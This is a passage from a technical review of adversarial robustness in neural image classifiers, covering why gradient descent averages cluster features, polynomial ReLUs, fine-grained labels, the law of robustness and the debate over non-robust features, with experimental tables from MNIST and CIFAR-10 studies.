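Under the same attack, the input's own neuron responds with 0.99³, or about 0.97. Each of the 50 negative neurons responds with 0.01³, a total of 0.00005, so the output barely changes. The attacker's best strategy is to move the input towards a single negative centre. Halfway there, both neurons respond with 0.5³ and their responses cancel. This requires removing half of one centre and adding half of the other, a perturbation of length √(0.5² + 0.5²) ≈ 0.71.

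No classifier can do better than 0.71, because that is half the distance between two centres. Min and Vidal (2025) prove this in *Gradient Flow Provably Learns Robust Classifiers for Orthonormal GMMs* for orthonormal Gaussian mixtures, which are round clusters around such centres. They also show that the most accurate classifier on unaltered inputs behaves almost exactly like a nearest-centre rule and is nearly as robust as possible, so accuracy and robustness do not conflict on these data.

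A network with a separate neuron for each centre can still be fragile. As in the example with 10,000 perpendicular inputs, plain ReLUs without biases let many weak responses outweigh a strong one. Here an attack of length 1/√51, or about 0.14, succeeds, which is only slightly longer than the 0.10 needed against the averaging classifier. The robust network that Frei and colleagues construct uses biases to suppress weak matches, and G does so by cubing.

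### Why gradient descent averages

When training starts from very small weights, the outputs are close to zero, so all the training examples have nearly the same loss and pull on the neurons about equally hard. Among the examples that activate a positive neuron, the positive ones pull it towards themselves and the negative ones push it away. Because a ReLU has slope 1 wherever it is active, a centre that barely activates a neuron pulls on it as hard as one that the neuron closely matches. The neuron therefore first turns towards the sum of the positive centres and grows only later.

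Min and Vidal could prove only part of this, so they stated the outcome as a conjecture and tested it in simulations. With ten clusters in 1,000 dimensions, all the neurons that mattered in a trained ReLU network pointed along one of the two class averages.

Li, Pan and colleagues prove the conjecture for ReLU networks in a slightly different setting. Their clusters are like those of Frei and colleagues, except that the centres are exactly perpendicular, and training changes only the first layer. After the first step, every positive neuron is active on every positive training example. From then on, training keeps the network's fit to the clusters balanced, because a cluster that the network fits better has a lower loss and contributes less to the gradient. Each neuron's weights end up close to an equally weighted sum of its class's centres. As in Frei and colleagues' theorem, the network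 predicts well, but attacks of order √(d/k) fool it, where d is the number of dimensions and k the number of clusters.

Unlike the KKT results, this theorem applies after a finite number of steps, roughly one divided by the learning rate. Its other conditions are extreme. For k clusters, the dimension must be at least of order k¹⁰ and the number of examples at least of order k⁷. Ignoring constants, ten clusters would need ten billion dimensions and ten million examples. Li, Pan and colleagues do not claim these conditions are the weakest possible, and in their simulations averaging already appeared with ten clusters, 3,072 dimensions and 1,000 examples. It still appeared when they increased the number of examples to 50,000.

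Averaging depended on a small learning rate and small starting weights, but changing these does not necessarily make the network robust, because the theorem of Frei and colleagues holds for any starting weights. Averaging is therefore only one way a network can be fragile on clustered data.

### Changing the activation

Min and Vidal's remedy is to replace the ReLU with a polynomial ReLU (pReLU). A neuron with weights w then outputs

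max(0, w·x)^p / ‖w‖^(p−1).

With p = 1 this is the ordinary ReLU. For inputs of length 1, it is the ReLU's output multiplied by cos^(p−1) of the angle between the input and the weights. Early in training, each centre's pull on the neuron scales with the same factor. Suppose a neuron has a cosine of 0.2 with one positive centre and 0.1 with another. With a ReLU the two centres pull equally hard, but with p = 3 the nearer one pulls four times as hard. As the neuron turns towards the nearer centre, that centre's relative pull grows, until the neuron points almost directly at it.

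In their later paper, Min and Vidal prove that for p above 2, gradient flow on a two-layer pReLU network finds a classifier close to G (or its counterpart for another power). When the clusters are tight, this classifier withstands attacks of nearly 0.71. The theorem covers less than their conjecture, although they describe it as a full proof for pReLU networks. The conjecture was about random starting weights and classification losses. The theorem uses squared loss and requires every centre to start with a neuron clearly closer to it than to any other centre of its class, which random weights in high dimensions do not satisfy. The weights must also start extremely small, at a scale of about 10⁻⁸⁰ for ten clusters with noise of length 0.1, ignoring constants and logarithms. In their simulations, random starting weights of about 10⁻⁷ were enough, though the neurons took longer to line up with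 the centres.

The remedy depends on several details of training. On 20 synthetic clusters in 2,000 dimensions, a pReLU network with p = 3 came close to the best possible robustness, but two-layer and four-layer ReLU networks and a tanh network did not. A network that cubed its responses without dividing by ‖w‖² was also fragile, even though it can represent the same functions as the pReLU network. The pReLU network was fragile too when it started from large weights. This is strong evidence for the selection claim, because the pReLU network and the version without the division fitted the same clean data perfectly and differed only in how the weights determine the function.

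Min and Vidal also trained two-layer networks to recognize MNIST digits:

| Attack | Accuracy with ReLU | Accuracy with pReLU, p = 2 | Accuracy with pReLU, p = 4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 98.1% | 98.2% | 98.0% |
| l-infinity, 0.05 | 51.2% | 84.4% | 91.3% |
| l-infinity, 0.1 | 4.0% | 34.6% | 63.7% |
| l2, 1 | 30.1% | 64.0% | 77.5% |
| l2, 2 | 0.7% | 10.1% | 23.9% |

These gains are large for a change that barely reduces accuracy and needs no adversarial training. However, it is doubtful that they come from separating cluster centres. Each digit has its own label in this task, so the labels don't merge the ten digit clusters. Min and Vidal also trained networks to tell odd digits from even ones, so that several digits shared each label. The pReLU networks were again more robust, but their neurons did not learn individual digits. The MNIST networks also started from weights of ordinary size,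 whereas on synthetic clusters large starting weights made the pReLU network fragile. Min and Vidal suggest that the gain on MNIST comes from hidden activations that vary more between images.

If the power p is too high, training stalls because a neuron's response and its gradient vanish for every input that is not almost perfectly aligned with it.

### Training on finer labels

Averaging happens because all the clusters in a class share the same label. If each training label names the cluster instead of the class, the network has a separate output for every cluster. Training on an example from one positive cluster then lowers the outputs for the other positive clusters instead of raising them.

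Li, Pan and colleagues prove that gradient descent on such labels aligns each output's neurons with the centre of its cluster. To recover the two classes, they add the predicted probabilities of the positive clusters and subtract those of the negative ones. The resulting classifier withstands attacks of order √d, which is the best possible up to a constant. The exponentials that turn outputs into probabilities suppress weak matches much as cubing does.

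Finer labels do not guarantee this outcome. Li, Pan and colleagues construct a network in which each output's neuron points along its own cluster's centre plus the sum of all the centres in its class. This network fits the cluster labels almost perfectly but is vulnerable to attacks of order √(d/k). On these labels, however, gradient descent has an implicit bias towards the robust solution.

They also tested finer labels on deep networks, using ResNet18, an 18-layer image classifier. The tasks were to separate odd from even digits in MNIST and the first five classes from the other five in CIFAR-10. Networks trained on all ten labels, with their outputs merged into two classes afterwards, were more robust than networks trained on just the two classes. Sanyal and colleagues had found the same on CIFAR-100, whose hundred classes form 20 groups. For every attack size they tried, a 50-layer network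 trained on the hundred labels, with its outputs then merged into the 20 groups, had a lower error under attack than one trained on the groups.

*Why Fine-grained Labels in Pretraining Benefit Generalization?* (2024) describes a related effect that does not involve attacks. In the model it analyses, finer labels make neurons learn the features of each subclass as well as those common to the class, which improves accuracy on hard test examples.

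The theory suggests that splitting a few classes should improve robustness only modestly. With ten orthonormal centres, the shortest attack has length 0.32 against the averaging classifier and 0.71 against the best possible one, a factor of 2.2. Making deep networks robust would take a much larger improvement. The ordinary CIFAR-10 network that Salvatore and colleagues tested had learned from all ten labels and still scored 0% under attack. Averaging could explain this only if networks also average within each class, for example over different breeds or poses of a dog. Testing that would require much finer labels. Li, Pan and colleagues point to earlier work in which labelling the parts of each object made image classifiers more robust.

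Adversarial training can also separate the centres, without extra labels. In the synthetic experiments by Li, Pan and colleagues, it worked best with attacks of length 40, about half the distance between two centres. The neurons then partly separated the centres, and the network was slightly less robust than one trained on cluster labels. In a toy problem based on their grid of discs, Sanyal and colleagues found instead that adversarial training left the most room around the data, followed by training with a separate label for each disc, and then ordinary training.

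### How long it takes to become robust

Even when the final solution is robust, gradient descent may approach it very slowly. Smorodinsky and colleagues prove this for the network

max(0, w₁x + b₁) − max(0, w₂x + b₂),

trained with an exponential loss on just two examples: x = −1, labelled −1, and x = 1, labelled +1. The most robust place for the boundary is 0, at a distance of 1 from both examples. Once each neuron is active on only one example, the boundary lies at

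(b₂ − b₁)/(w₁ − w₂).

During training, the numerator approaches a constant B set by the starting weights, while the denominator keeps growing. When w₁ + b₁ equals u, the next step increases it by an amount proportional to e^(−u), so it grows only like ln(t), where t is the number of steps. The distance between the boundary and its best position therefore shrinks like 1/ln(t). This holds for almost all starting weights from which the network learns to classify both examples.

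Of their 10,000 simulated runs, 2,368 reached a low training loss. In about a tenth of those, the magnitude of B was at least 1. In these runs, the denominator would have to reach about 100 for the boundary to come within 0.01 of its best position, and that would take at least around 10⁴³ steps. When the biases start at zero, as is usual, the boundary starts at exactly 0. Training first moves it away and then very slowly brings it back.

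This slow rate does not explain severe fragility, although Smorodinsky and colleagues are right to call it prohibitive for anyone who needs a nearly perfect margin. By the same formula, a run with B = 1 is within 0.1 of the best boundary after about 440,000 steps at their learning rate of 0.05. It then has at least 90% of the best possible margin, compared with 14% for the averaging classifier with 100 centres. Smorodinsky and colleagues expect convergence to be no faster in large networks, but they have not proved this.

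Faster methods exist for linear models. One increases the step size as the loss falls, so the gap shrinks like 1/t instead. It is unclear whether such methods lead nonlinear networks to equally robust solutions, and overly large steps can switch ReLU neurons off permanently. With the squared loss, as in Min and Vidal's theorem for pReLU networks, the weights settle at a finite size, so this cause of slowness does not arise.

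### Do deep networks average features?

Researchers have demonstrated averaging in two-layer networks and in the last layers of a deep network, but not throughout a deep network. In the clearest test on photographs, Li, Pan and colleagues took a ResNet18 already trained on CIFAR-10, replaced its final layer with a small two-layer network and trained only the new part. They defined each class's centre as its average activations. When they merged the ten classes into two labels of five, each neuron's weights lined up about equally with all five centres under its label. When they kept ten separate labels, each output's weights lined up mainly with the centre of its own class.

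So the last layers of a deep network can average features. But the earlier layers had already learned from all ten labels to place the classes in separate clusters. A network trained from the start on two labels might never form those clusters. The experiments that trained whole networks on finer labels do not resolve this, because they measured robustness and not what the neurons had learned. Finer labels also give a network more information about each image, which could improve robustness in some other way.

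There is some evidence that pretrained networks arrange images in clusters. Min and Vidal found clusters in the features that a pretrained 152-layer network computes from photographs of objects, and a pReLU classifier trained on those features was more robust than a ReLU one. *Certified Robustness from Approximate Gaussian Mixture Structures in Pretrained Latent Spaces* (Emmanouilidis, Ding and colleagues, 2026) uses such approximate clusters to build classifiers with guaranteed robustness. But separating the clusters in the last layers may not be enough to stop attacks on pixels, because the earlier layers can turn a tiny change in the pixels into a large change in the features.

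Real subclasses are also unlikely to be perpendicular, since two breeds of dog, for example, probably share features. This may make averaging more common. *Learning Gaussian Multi-Index Models with Gradient Flow* (Simsek et al., 2025) studies a regression problem in which a network has to learn several hidden directions. In simulations, the network learned all of them when they were nearly perpendicular. Once the directions are similar enough, their average becomes a stable solution where training can get stuck. The more directions there are, the less similar they need to be for this to happen.

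Li, Pan and colleagues conjecture that deep networks average in more complicated ways, by combining many local, meaningful features into one that predicts the label well but is easy to attack. They compare this to superposition, in which one neuron encodes several unrelated concepts. A direct test would be to train a deep network on coarse labels, look for subclass features in its middle layers, and check whether attacks work by exploiting the neurons that combine them.

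## Do more parameters make a network more fragile or less?

Widening a network does not make it robust in the setting Frei and colleagues study, because their fragility theorem holds at any width. Hao and Zhang's linear models are fragile even with far more parameters than training examples. However, *A Universal Law of Robustness via Isoperimetry* (Bubeck and Sellke, 2021) seems to favor larger models, since it proves that a model can fit noisy data smoothly only if it has many more parameters than an exact fit requires.

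### The law of robustness

Here, a smooth function is one with a small Lipschitz constant, the most its output can change per unit change in the input. If a model outputs 1 on some input and has a Lipschitz constant of 2, an attacker has to move the input by at least 0.5 to bring the output to 0.

Suppose a model with p parameters learns from n examples, each with d input values and a length of about 1. The labels lie between −1 and 1 and contain noise of variance σ². If the model's average squared training error is σ² − ε or less, then with high probability its Lipschitz constant is at least of order

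(ε/σ) √(nd/p).

A Lipschitz constant near 1 therefore requires about nd parameters, whereas about n are usually enough to fit the data exactly. If we ignore the noise factor, a model with 10,000 parameters that fits 1,000 examples of 1,000 values each has a Lipschitz constant of at least about 10. With a million parameters, the bound falls to about 1.

Bubeck, Li and Nagaraj (2020), in *A law of robustness for two-layers neural networks*, had conjectured this for networks with one hidden layer. Such a network can memorize random labels with about one neuron for every d examples, but they argued that a smooth fit takes about one neuron per example. That many neurons are enough, because each can switch on only near its own example, as in the robust network of Vardi and colleagues. In a small experiment, the steepest slope they found stayed roughly constant as d grew when the network had n neurons,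 but grew in proportion to √d when it had 10n/d neurons.

### Why a small model has to be steep

The proof relies on isoperimetry, a property of some high-dimensional data that makes every smooth function nearly constant on almost all inputs. If a function has Lipschitz constant L, the probability that its output on a random input differs from its mean by t or more is at most

2 exp(−dt²/(2cL²)),

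where c is a constant that depends on the data. Points spread evenly over a sphere have this property. With d = 3,072 and c = L = 1, the output differs from its mean by 0.1 or more on fewer than one input in a million.

Take one fixed function and give the n inputs random labels of +1 or −1. To fit them, the function must output +1 on about half the inputs and −1 on the rest. Its mean is at least 1 away from one of those values, so it takes that value on a random input with probability at most about e^(−d/L²), leaving out constants. The chance that it fits all the labels is at most about e^(−nd/L²). A model with p parameters can represent only about e^p noticeably different functions, up to logarithmic factors, so probably none of them fits unless p is at least about nd/L².

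This count assumes that the parameters are not extremely large, because a single huge parameter could encode many functions. Bubeck and Sellke construct a three-layer network with unbounded weights that violates the law. For two-layer ReLU networks, *A law of robustness for two-layer neural networks with arbitrary weights* (2026) proves the law up to a logarithmic factor without limiting the weights.

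The law also depends on label noise. If the labels followed a smooth rule exactly, a small model might contain that rule and fit all the data. The law is therefore relevant to the claim about noise, but it gives no reason to expect a small network trained on clean labels to be steep. Even with noisy labels, a small model can stay smooth by not fitting the noise, and Bubeck and Sellke suggest early stopping for this purpose.

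### How large is nd?

Counting every pixel value as a dimension gives CIFAR-10 an nd of 154 million. Bubeck and Sellke expect the relevant dimension to be much lower, because images vary in far fewer ways than they have pixels. For MNIST they consider effective dimensions between 15 and 150. They give no estimate for CIFAR-10, but the table uses the same range for it.

| | MNIST | CIFAR-10 |
|---|---|---|
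| Training images, n | 60,000 | 50,000 |
| Values per image | 784 | 3,072 |
| nd, counting every value | 47 million | 154 million |
| nd, effective dimension 15 to 150 | 0.9 to 9 million | 0.75 to 7.5 million |

The choice of dimension matters even more for ImageNet. Bubeck and Sellke count 14 million images and assume an effective dimension a couple of orders of magnitude below the 200,000 values in each image. The law then requires 10 to 100 billion parameters, and they suggest that robust ImageNet models may not exist yet because current networks are too small. But they also cite an estimate that puts ImageNet's dimension at about 40. With that estimate, the law would require about 560 million parameters, which is within the range of 100 million to a billion that they give for current networks. They warn, however, that data confined to a small region can behave as if it had a higher dimension.

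The count also changes if the data do not satisfy isoperimetry. *A Law of Robustness beyond Isoperimetry* (Wu, Huang and Zhang, 2023) proves a bound of √(n/p) for any data of bounded size. This bound would allow a smooth fit of CIFAR-10 with only about 50,000 parameters, but it does not show that so few are enough, since a weaker assumption gives a weaker bound. Wu and colleagues also say they have proved the two-layer conjecture for weights of moderate size, but the conjecture counts neurons, each with about d parameters. *A Law of Robustness for Log-Concave Covariates* (Peter, 2026) studies an intermediate kind of data, on which smooth functions vary more than isoperimetry allows. The original bound still holds there for models of moderate size, but it can weaken when a model's complexity is much greater than the number of training examples.

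Wu and colleagues give another bound, which applies to models of any size. Any function that fits the noise in n training examples of dimension d has a Lipschitz constant of at least order n^(1/d), because a large enough training set contains differently labelled examples that are close together. They call this a curse of big data. It hardly affects images, since n^(1/d) is about 1.004 for 50,000 examples of dimension 3,072, and only about 1.3 even if the dimension is 40.

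### Why a large model can still be fragile

The law sets a minimum steepness for a model, and a large model can be much steeper. The counting argument covers every function the model could represent, regardless of which one training finds. Size is therefore necessary for a smooth fit to noise but does not guarantee one.

Hao and Zhang's diverging adversarial risk in linear models is consistent with this. Bombari, Kiyani and Mondelli (2023), in *Beyond the Universal Law of Robustness*, note that a linear model has p = d, so the bound cannot fall below order √n however many features it has. Each new feature adds a parameter, but it also adds a dimension. In the earlier example with 1,000 training points, a million tail features and noise of variance 0.1, an exact fit makes ε equal to σ², and the law's expression comes to √(0.1 × 1,000) = 10. The fitted weights do have a length of about 10.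 (The signal feature varies too much for isoperimetry, but the tail features, which absorb the noise, satisfy it.)

The law doesn't apply to the theorem of Frei and colleagues at all, because their labels have no noise.

Bombari and colleagues show that two kinds of model with the same number of parameters can differ completely in robustness. They define a model's sensitivity at a test input as the length of the input times the slope of the output there. A robust model's sensitivity stays bounded as the amount of data grows.

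The random-features model is a two-layer network whose first layer keeps its random starting weights while training sets only the output weights. For most common smooth activations, its sensitivity provably grows at least like n^(1/6) when n is small compared with d^1.5, no matter how far the number of neurons exceeds nd. Adding neurons doesn't help because it adds terms to the slope but shrinks the fitted output weights at the same rate, and the two effects cancel. The remaining sensitivity depends on the average slope of the activation. If that isn't zero, the random features contain a linear function of the input, which the model can use to fit noise much as linear regression does.

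The other kind is a lazy two-layer network with an even activation, which gives the same response to z and −z, as z² does. Its sensitivity is at most of order √(nd/p), up to a logarithmic factor, so it becomes robust at about the smallest size the law allows. The proof requires the number of neurons to grow no faster than d.

The activation also explains why Hao and Zhang's wide networks stay fragile with far more than nd parameters. These networks use ReLUs, which make them almost linear models in very high dimensions. With an even activation, the linear part of the kernel cancels. In simulations by Bombari and colleagues, the sensitivity of lazy networks with the even activation z² kept falling as the networks grew, while with tanh, which is not even, it levelled off about ten times higher. The difference was still visible on pairs of classes from MNIST and CIFAR-10. Other common activations,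 such as the ReLU, are not even either, so this favourable case is weak evidence about networks in use.

### When width makes adversarial training worse

Adversarial training does not necessarily make random-features models robust. Hassani and Javanmard (2022), in *The curse of overparametrization in adversarial training*, derive an exact formula for the error of these adversarially trained models under attack when the number of neurons, the number of examples and the dimension grow in proportion. They assume that the inputs are Gaussian, that the true function is linear with a weight vector of length 1, and that the attacker can move an input by a fixed l2 distance.

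With almost no attack, the error is lowest at infinite width. With three training examples per input dimension and attacks of length 1 or more, the error under attack rises with width, peaks when there are more neurons than examples, and then falls, but never below the error of a model that always outputs zero.

That last comparison sounds worse than it is, because the attack is strong enough to make even the true function do worse than always outputting zero. With label noise of variance 0.5, an attack of length 1 raises the true function's squared error from 0.5 to about 2.6, while always outputting zero gives an error of 1.5. The results for weak attacks are more informative. In one setting with attacks of length 0.1 and at least 100 examples per dimension, the error under attack rose with width over the whole range that Hassani and Javanmard plotted.

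These results don't contradict the law, since an adversarially trained model doesn't have to fit the noise. As Hassani and Javanmard point out, a model with fewer parameters than examples may fit the data imperfectly and have a small Lipschitz constant.

### From steepness to errors

A Lipschitz constant is a function's steepest slope anywhere, and the point where that slope occurs may be far from any input that matters. Bubeck and Sellke note that a function can fit noise while its average squared slope is exponentially small. The law therefore doesn't show that a small model is fragile on typical inputs.

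von Berg, Fono and colleagues (2026), in *The Price of Robustness*, address this by using class stability, which is the average distance from an input to the nearest point that the classifier labels differently. They consider classifiers whose training error is clearly below the best error that any model of their kind can achieve on new data. When p exceeds n, they prove that the stability of such a classifier is at most of order √(p/(nd)). With about as many parameters as examples, the average distance is then at most of order 1/√d.

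But this adds little for data in a single isoperimetric cloud. The distance to the boundary, counted as negative on one side, is a smooth function, so it is nearly constant across the cloud. If each label covers about half the cloud, that constant has to be close to zero. The average distance from a data point to the boundary is therefore at most of order 1/√d for every such classifier, however many parameters it has. Hassani and Javanmard make the related point that, on such data, attacks much longer than 1/√d defeat any model. They conclude that resisting shorter attacks with a smooth exact fit requires p to grow only in proportion to n. The extra factor of d matters when the classes lie in separate clusters. Bubeck and Sellke's theorem covers that case, and von Berg and colleagues say that theirs extends to it.

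It is also unclear whether a smooth fit to the training data is robust on new data, which Bubeck and Sellke call a "fantastic open problem". *Does Order Matter* (More, Das and colleagues, 2026) proves that a model's error can be small on training data under attack but larger on new data. If a model with Lipschitz constant L fits noisy training labels exactly, an attack of length ρ can raise its squared training error to at most L²ρ², but its error on new data is at least σ², the variance of the label noise. With L = 1, ρ = 0.1 and σ² = 0.1, the training error under attack is at most 0.01 and the test error is at least 0.1. This gap comes from noise in the test labels, which no model could predict, so it isn't evidence of fragility.

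More and colleagues also derive lower bounds on the Lipschitz constant from the error under attack. One has the same n^(1/d) order as the bound by Wu and colleagues, and the other depends on the attack length. Neither bound includes the number of parameters, so these results do not predict that a larger network will be more robust on new data. More and colleagues leave experiments to future work.

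### What happens when networks grow

Von Berg and colleagues used ordinary training on MNIST and CIFAR-10 to fit fully connected networks with 128 to 2,048 neurons per layer, stopping once the networks classified at least 99% of the training images correctly. They then estimated class stability as the average length of the shortest successful l2 attack. On CIFAR-10, stability grew with width and then levelled off. Convolutional networks showed a similar trend. The widest eight-layer network has about 36 million parameters, so stability was already growing well below the 154 million parameters calculated from the full pixel count.

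Eight-layer networks on MNIST were an exception: their stability at first fell as they became wider. Von Berg and colleagues traced this to training time. Narrow networks needed up to seven passes over the data to reach 99% accuracy, while the widest needed two. The extra passes made the narrow networks more stable, because further training keeps pushing the decision boundary away from examples the network already classifies correctly. When every network trained for seven passes, stability rose with width throughout.

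Even with these gains, the networks were far from robust. Attacks of length up to 2 changed the predicted class of more than 90% of the test images at every model size, although most of the failed attacks were on the largest networks. The fully connected networks also classified only about half of the unaltered CIFAR-10 test images correctly.

Size has a much larger effect on robust accuracy in adversarial training. Bubeck and Sellke discuss the MNIST experiments from *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, which trained networks of different sizes on attacked images. Robust accuracy jumped from about 10% to about 90% at roughly 200,000 parameters and reached about 95% at 3 million. Chance level for ten digits is 10%, so the smallest networks had learned nothing useful under attack. Ordinary training would have let them fit the digits with a fragile function, but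 adversarial training penalizes such a fit.

Bubeck and Sellke compare these sizes with their estimate of 1 to 10 million parameters for MNIST, and call the comparison highly speculative. The jump comes below that range, which itself spans a factor of ten. The experiments also used l-infinity attacks and measured accuracy on test images, while the law concerns l2 distance and training error. The comparison shows at most that the law gives a better estimate than the old rule of one parameter per example, which gives about 60,000.

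Bubeck and Sellke cite several other studies in which larger networks were much more robust. Hassani and Javanmard, however, cite a study in which wider networks were more accurate on unaltered images but their predictions were often less stable under perturbation.

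## Are adversarial examples useful patterns rather than errors of fitting?

The law of robustness and the linear theorems both start from noise that a model has to fit. In *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features*, Ilyas, Santurkar and colleagues (2019) instead claim that networks are fragile because they learn non-robust features, which predict the label on both training images and new ones. Ordinary training rewards only accuracy, so a faint pixel pattern that predicts "dog" counts for as much as a visible pair of ears.

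### Defining a non-robust feature

Suppose there are two classes, with labels y of +1 and −1. A feature is any function f that turns an image into a number, scaled to have mean 0 and variance 1 on the data. Ilyas and colleagues define three properties:

- A feature is ρ-useful if the average of y·f(x) is at least ρ, for some ρ above 0.
- It is γ-robustly useful if that average is still at least γ, for some γ above 0, after an attacker has perturbed each image to make y·f(x) as small as possible.
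- It is useful but non-robust if it is ρ-useful for some ρ clearly above 0 but not γ-robustly useful for any γ.

For example, suppose each of the 3,072 numbers in a CIFAR-10-sized image equals 0.01y plus independent noise with a standard deviation of 0.2. Each number alone predicts the class poorly, but the sign of their sum is right about 99.7% of the time, and the scaled sum is 0.94-useful. An attacker who shifts every number by 0.02 against the label, which is within the usual limit of 0.031, changes the scaled sum's usefulness from 0.94 to −0.94. If the signal were 0.2y instead of 0.01y, the scaled sum would still be 0.84-useful after an attack at the full limit.

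Such features can make even the most accurate classifier fragile. Ilyas and colleagues analyse two classes of Gaussian inputs with opposite means and the same covariance. Suppose the first coordinate has mean ±1 and variance 1, and the second has mean ±0.1 and variance 0.001. The most accurate classifier weights each coordinate by its mean divided by its variance, so it predicts the sign of x₁ + 100x₂. It is right 99.95% of the time, but a shift of 0.11 in x₂ moves an input at the class mean to the decision boundary. A classifier that uses only x₁ is right only 84% of the time, but the same input must shift by 1 to reach its boundary. Unlimited data would not help, because the fragile classifier is already the best one for unaltered inputs. Ilyas and colleagues show that adversarial training acts as if the variances were larger, which reduces the weight on x₂.

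The definition of a useful, non-robust feature has a weakness, because the output of any accurate but fragile network meets it, whatever made the network fragile. Nakkiran (2019), in *Adversarial Examples are Just Bugs, Too*, calls the definition vacuous because every data distribution has non-robust features in this sense. Goh (2019), in *Two Examples of Useful, Non-Robust Features*, points out that adding a robust, useful feature to a fragile, useless one produces such a feature. The case that adversarial examples are useful patterns therefore depends on experiments.

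### Training on images without non-robust features

Ilyas and colleagues first tried to remove non-robust features from CIFAR-10. They adversarially trained a ResNet-50, a 50-layer image classifier, against l2 attacks of length 0.5. For each training image x, they picked another training image at random and adjusted its pixels by gradient descent until it produced nearly the same activations as x in the robust network's last hidden layer. They gave this new image x's label. It contains the features that the robust network detects in x, and the rest is unrelated to the label because it comes from the random image.

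They then trained a fresh network on the new images in the ordinary way and tested it on the original test images. As a control, they repeated the procedure with an ordinary network in place of the robust one.

| Training | Accuracy without attack | l2 attack of 0.25 | l2 attack of 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary, original images | 95.3% | 4.5% | 0.0% |
| Adversarial, original images | 90.8% | 82.5% | 70.9% |
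| Ordinary, images rebuilt from the robust network | 85.4% | 48.2% | 21.9% |
| Ordinary, images rebuilt from the ordinary network | 87.7% | 0.8% | 0.0% |

*Discussion and Author Responses* (Engstrom, Ilyas and colleagues, 2019), part of an exchange with critics in the online journal Distill, calls this a counterexample to any claim that overparameterization or gradient descent makes networks fragile on every data set. That is a fair reading, but the proofs for two-layer networks never covered every data set. The new images also contain information from a network that adversarial training had already made robust. Even so, the procedure lost most of the robustness at length 0.5.

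Li, Wang and colleagues (2023), in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Real Features*, tested networks trained on images altered to keep only robust features. Under AutoAttack, a standard suite of strong attacks, the networks were largely non-robust, so even less of their reported robustness may be real. Ilyas and colleagues had tried up to 2,500 gradient steps and a second attack method, and neither cut accuracy by more than two points. Li, Wang and colleagues also doubt that real data sets contain extractable robust features. This doubt is hard to reconcile with the best adversarially trained networks, which keep about 75% accuracy on CIFAR-10 under strong attacks.

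### Training on perturbations with the wrong labels

The better-known experiment does the reverse and leaves only non-robust features to learn from. Ilyas and colleagues took each CIFAR-10 training image, added a perturbation of length at most 0.5 that pushed an ordinary network towards a chosen target class, and labelled the image with that class. To a person, the images look mislabelled, such as a frog labelled "horse". They then trained a new network on these images alone and tested it on unaltered images with their correct labels.

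They chose the targets either at random or by always taking the next class in the list. They also ran the experiment on Restricted ImageNet, which has nine groups of animals, with perturbations of length up to 3.

| Training images | Test accuracy, CIFAR-10 | Test accuracy, Restricted ImageNet |
|---|---|---|
| Original | 95.3% | 96.6% |
| Perturbed, random target | 63.3% | 87.9% |
| Perturbed, next class as target | 43.7% | 64.4% |

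In the training set where each perturbed image has the next class as its label, every frog is labeled "horse", so a network that learned what frogs look like would classify the test frogs as horses. The trained network gave the correct class for 43.7% of the CIFAR-10 test images and the next class for 16.2%. When Ilyas and colleagues computed the perturbations from a robust network instead, a network trained on the resulting images gave the correct class for 5.8% and the next class for 65.5%.

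The version with random targets is weaker evidence, because the perturbations can also contain traces of robust features. Suppose a robust feature is 1 for cats and −1 for dogs, and an attack can shift it by 0.1. Random labels make the original feature useless for predicting the label, but the attack shifts it towards the image's new label, and a network can learn from that shift. *Robust Feature Leakage* (Goh, 2019) finds that such traces can account for at least 23.5 of 88 percentage points of accuracy in an experiment of this kind. Leakage cannot explain the result when the target is the next class. In the cat and dog example, the feature would start at −1 relative to the new label and the attack would raise it only to −0.9, so it would still mislead the new network.

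This version also answers Goh's objection about mixed features. If the attack had reversed only the useless part of a mixture, the useful part would still have indicated the original class, and the new network would have learned to misclassify test images.

Non-robust features, unlike fitted noise, offer a simple explanation for why attacks transfer between networks trained on different images. Both networks can learn the same patterns, so reversing a pattern fools both. Ilyas and colleagues tested this explanation by training five architectures on the images with next-class labels. The architectures that learned more from those images were also fooled more often, when trained normally, by attacks computed from the original ResNet-50. This result is consistent with the explanation, though five architectures are a small sample.

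### Adversarial examples that contain nothing useful

Nakkiran showed that adversarial examples without useful patterns also exist. A standard attack changes an image to lower the network's loss on the target class. Nakkiran's attack also tried to keep ten other networks predicting the true class. All the networks were ResNet18s trained on CIFAR-10 from different random starting weights. The attack therefore had to use weaknesses that the other ten did not share.

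Nakkiran then tried the attacks on a newly trained network and repeated the relabelling experiment with the next class as the target.

| Attack | Success on attacked network | Success on new network | Trained on perturbed images: predicts true class | Trained on perturbed images: predicts next class |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard, l-infinity 8/255 | 99.6% | 52.1% | 23.7% | 40.4% |
| Nakkiran's, l-infinity 8/255 | 98.6% | 0.8% | 2.5% | 75.9% |
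| Standard, l2 2.5 | 99.9% | 82.5% | 33.2% | 27.3% |
| Nakkiran's, l2 2.5 | 99.3% | 1.7% | 2.8% | 70.8% |

Almost every image therefore has both kinds of adversarial example within the usual l-infinity limit. Engstrom and colleagues accept this and say they never meant to claim that all adversarial examples come from useful features. They argue that fixing a network's errors of fitting will not make it robust while it still relies on non-robust features. They also note that the attacks that failed to transfer were the ones from which a new network learned nothing, as their account of transfer predicts.

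These perturbations do not support the noise claim either. All of Nakkiran's networks had fitted the same images with the same labels, including any wrong ones. In the linear theory, such models would have identical weights and share every adversarial example. The weaknesses that Nakkiran's attack exploits must therefore depend on something that varies between training runs, such as the random starting weights.

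A second experiment by Nakkiran supports the noise claim directly. The images are the size of CIFAR-10's and either all black (−1) or all white (+1), with random noise of up to 0.1 on each pixel. 10% of them have the wrong label. A linear classifier can separate the classes perfectly and resist shifts of up to 0.9 per pixel. Nakkiran trained a ResNet18 on 10,000 of these images until it fitted 99.9% of the labels. A shift of 0.01 per pixel was then enough to change its prediction on almost every test image. After one pass over the data, before it had fitted the wrong labels, the network was robust.

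The effect required both the pixel noise and the wrong labels. As in Sanyal and colleagues' experiment with noisy 0s and 1s, the wrong labels had this effect even though the attacker could not reach any mislabelled training image. This is some of the clearest evidence that fitted noise alone can make a deep network fragile, though a task this easy with 10% random label errors is very different from CIFAR-10.

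### Do other kinds of learning use these patterns?

A pattern can help a network predict labels without being informative about images in general. Li, Wang and colleagues tested this with three methods that learn without labels. Contrastive learning trains a network to give similar responses to altered copies of the same image. Masked image modelling trains it to fill in missing patches, and a diffusion model learns to remove added noise.

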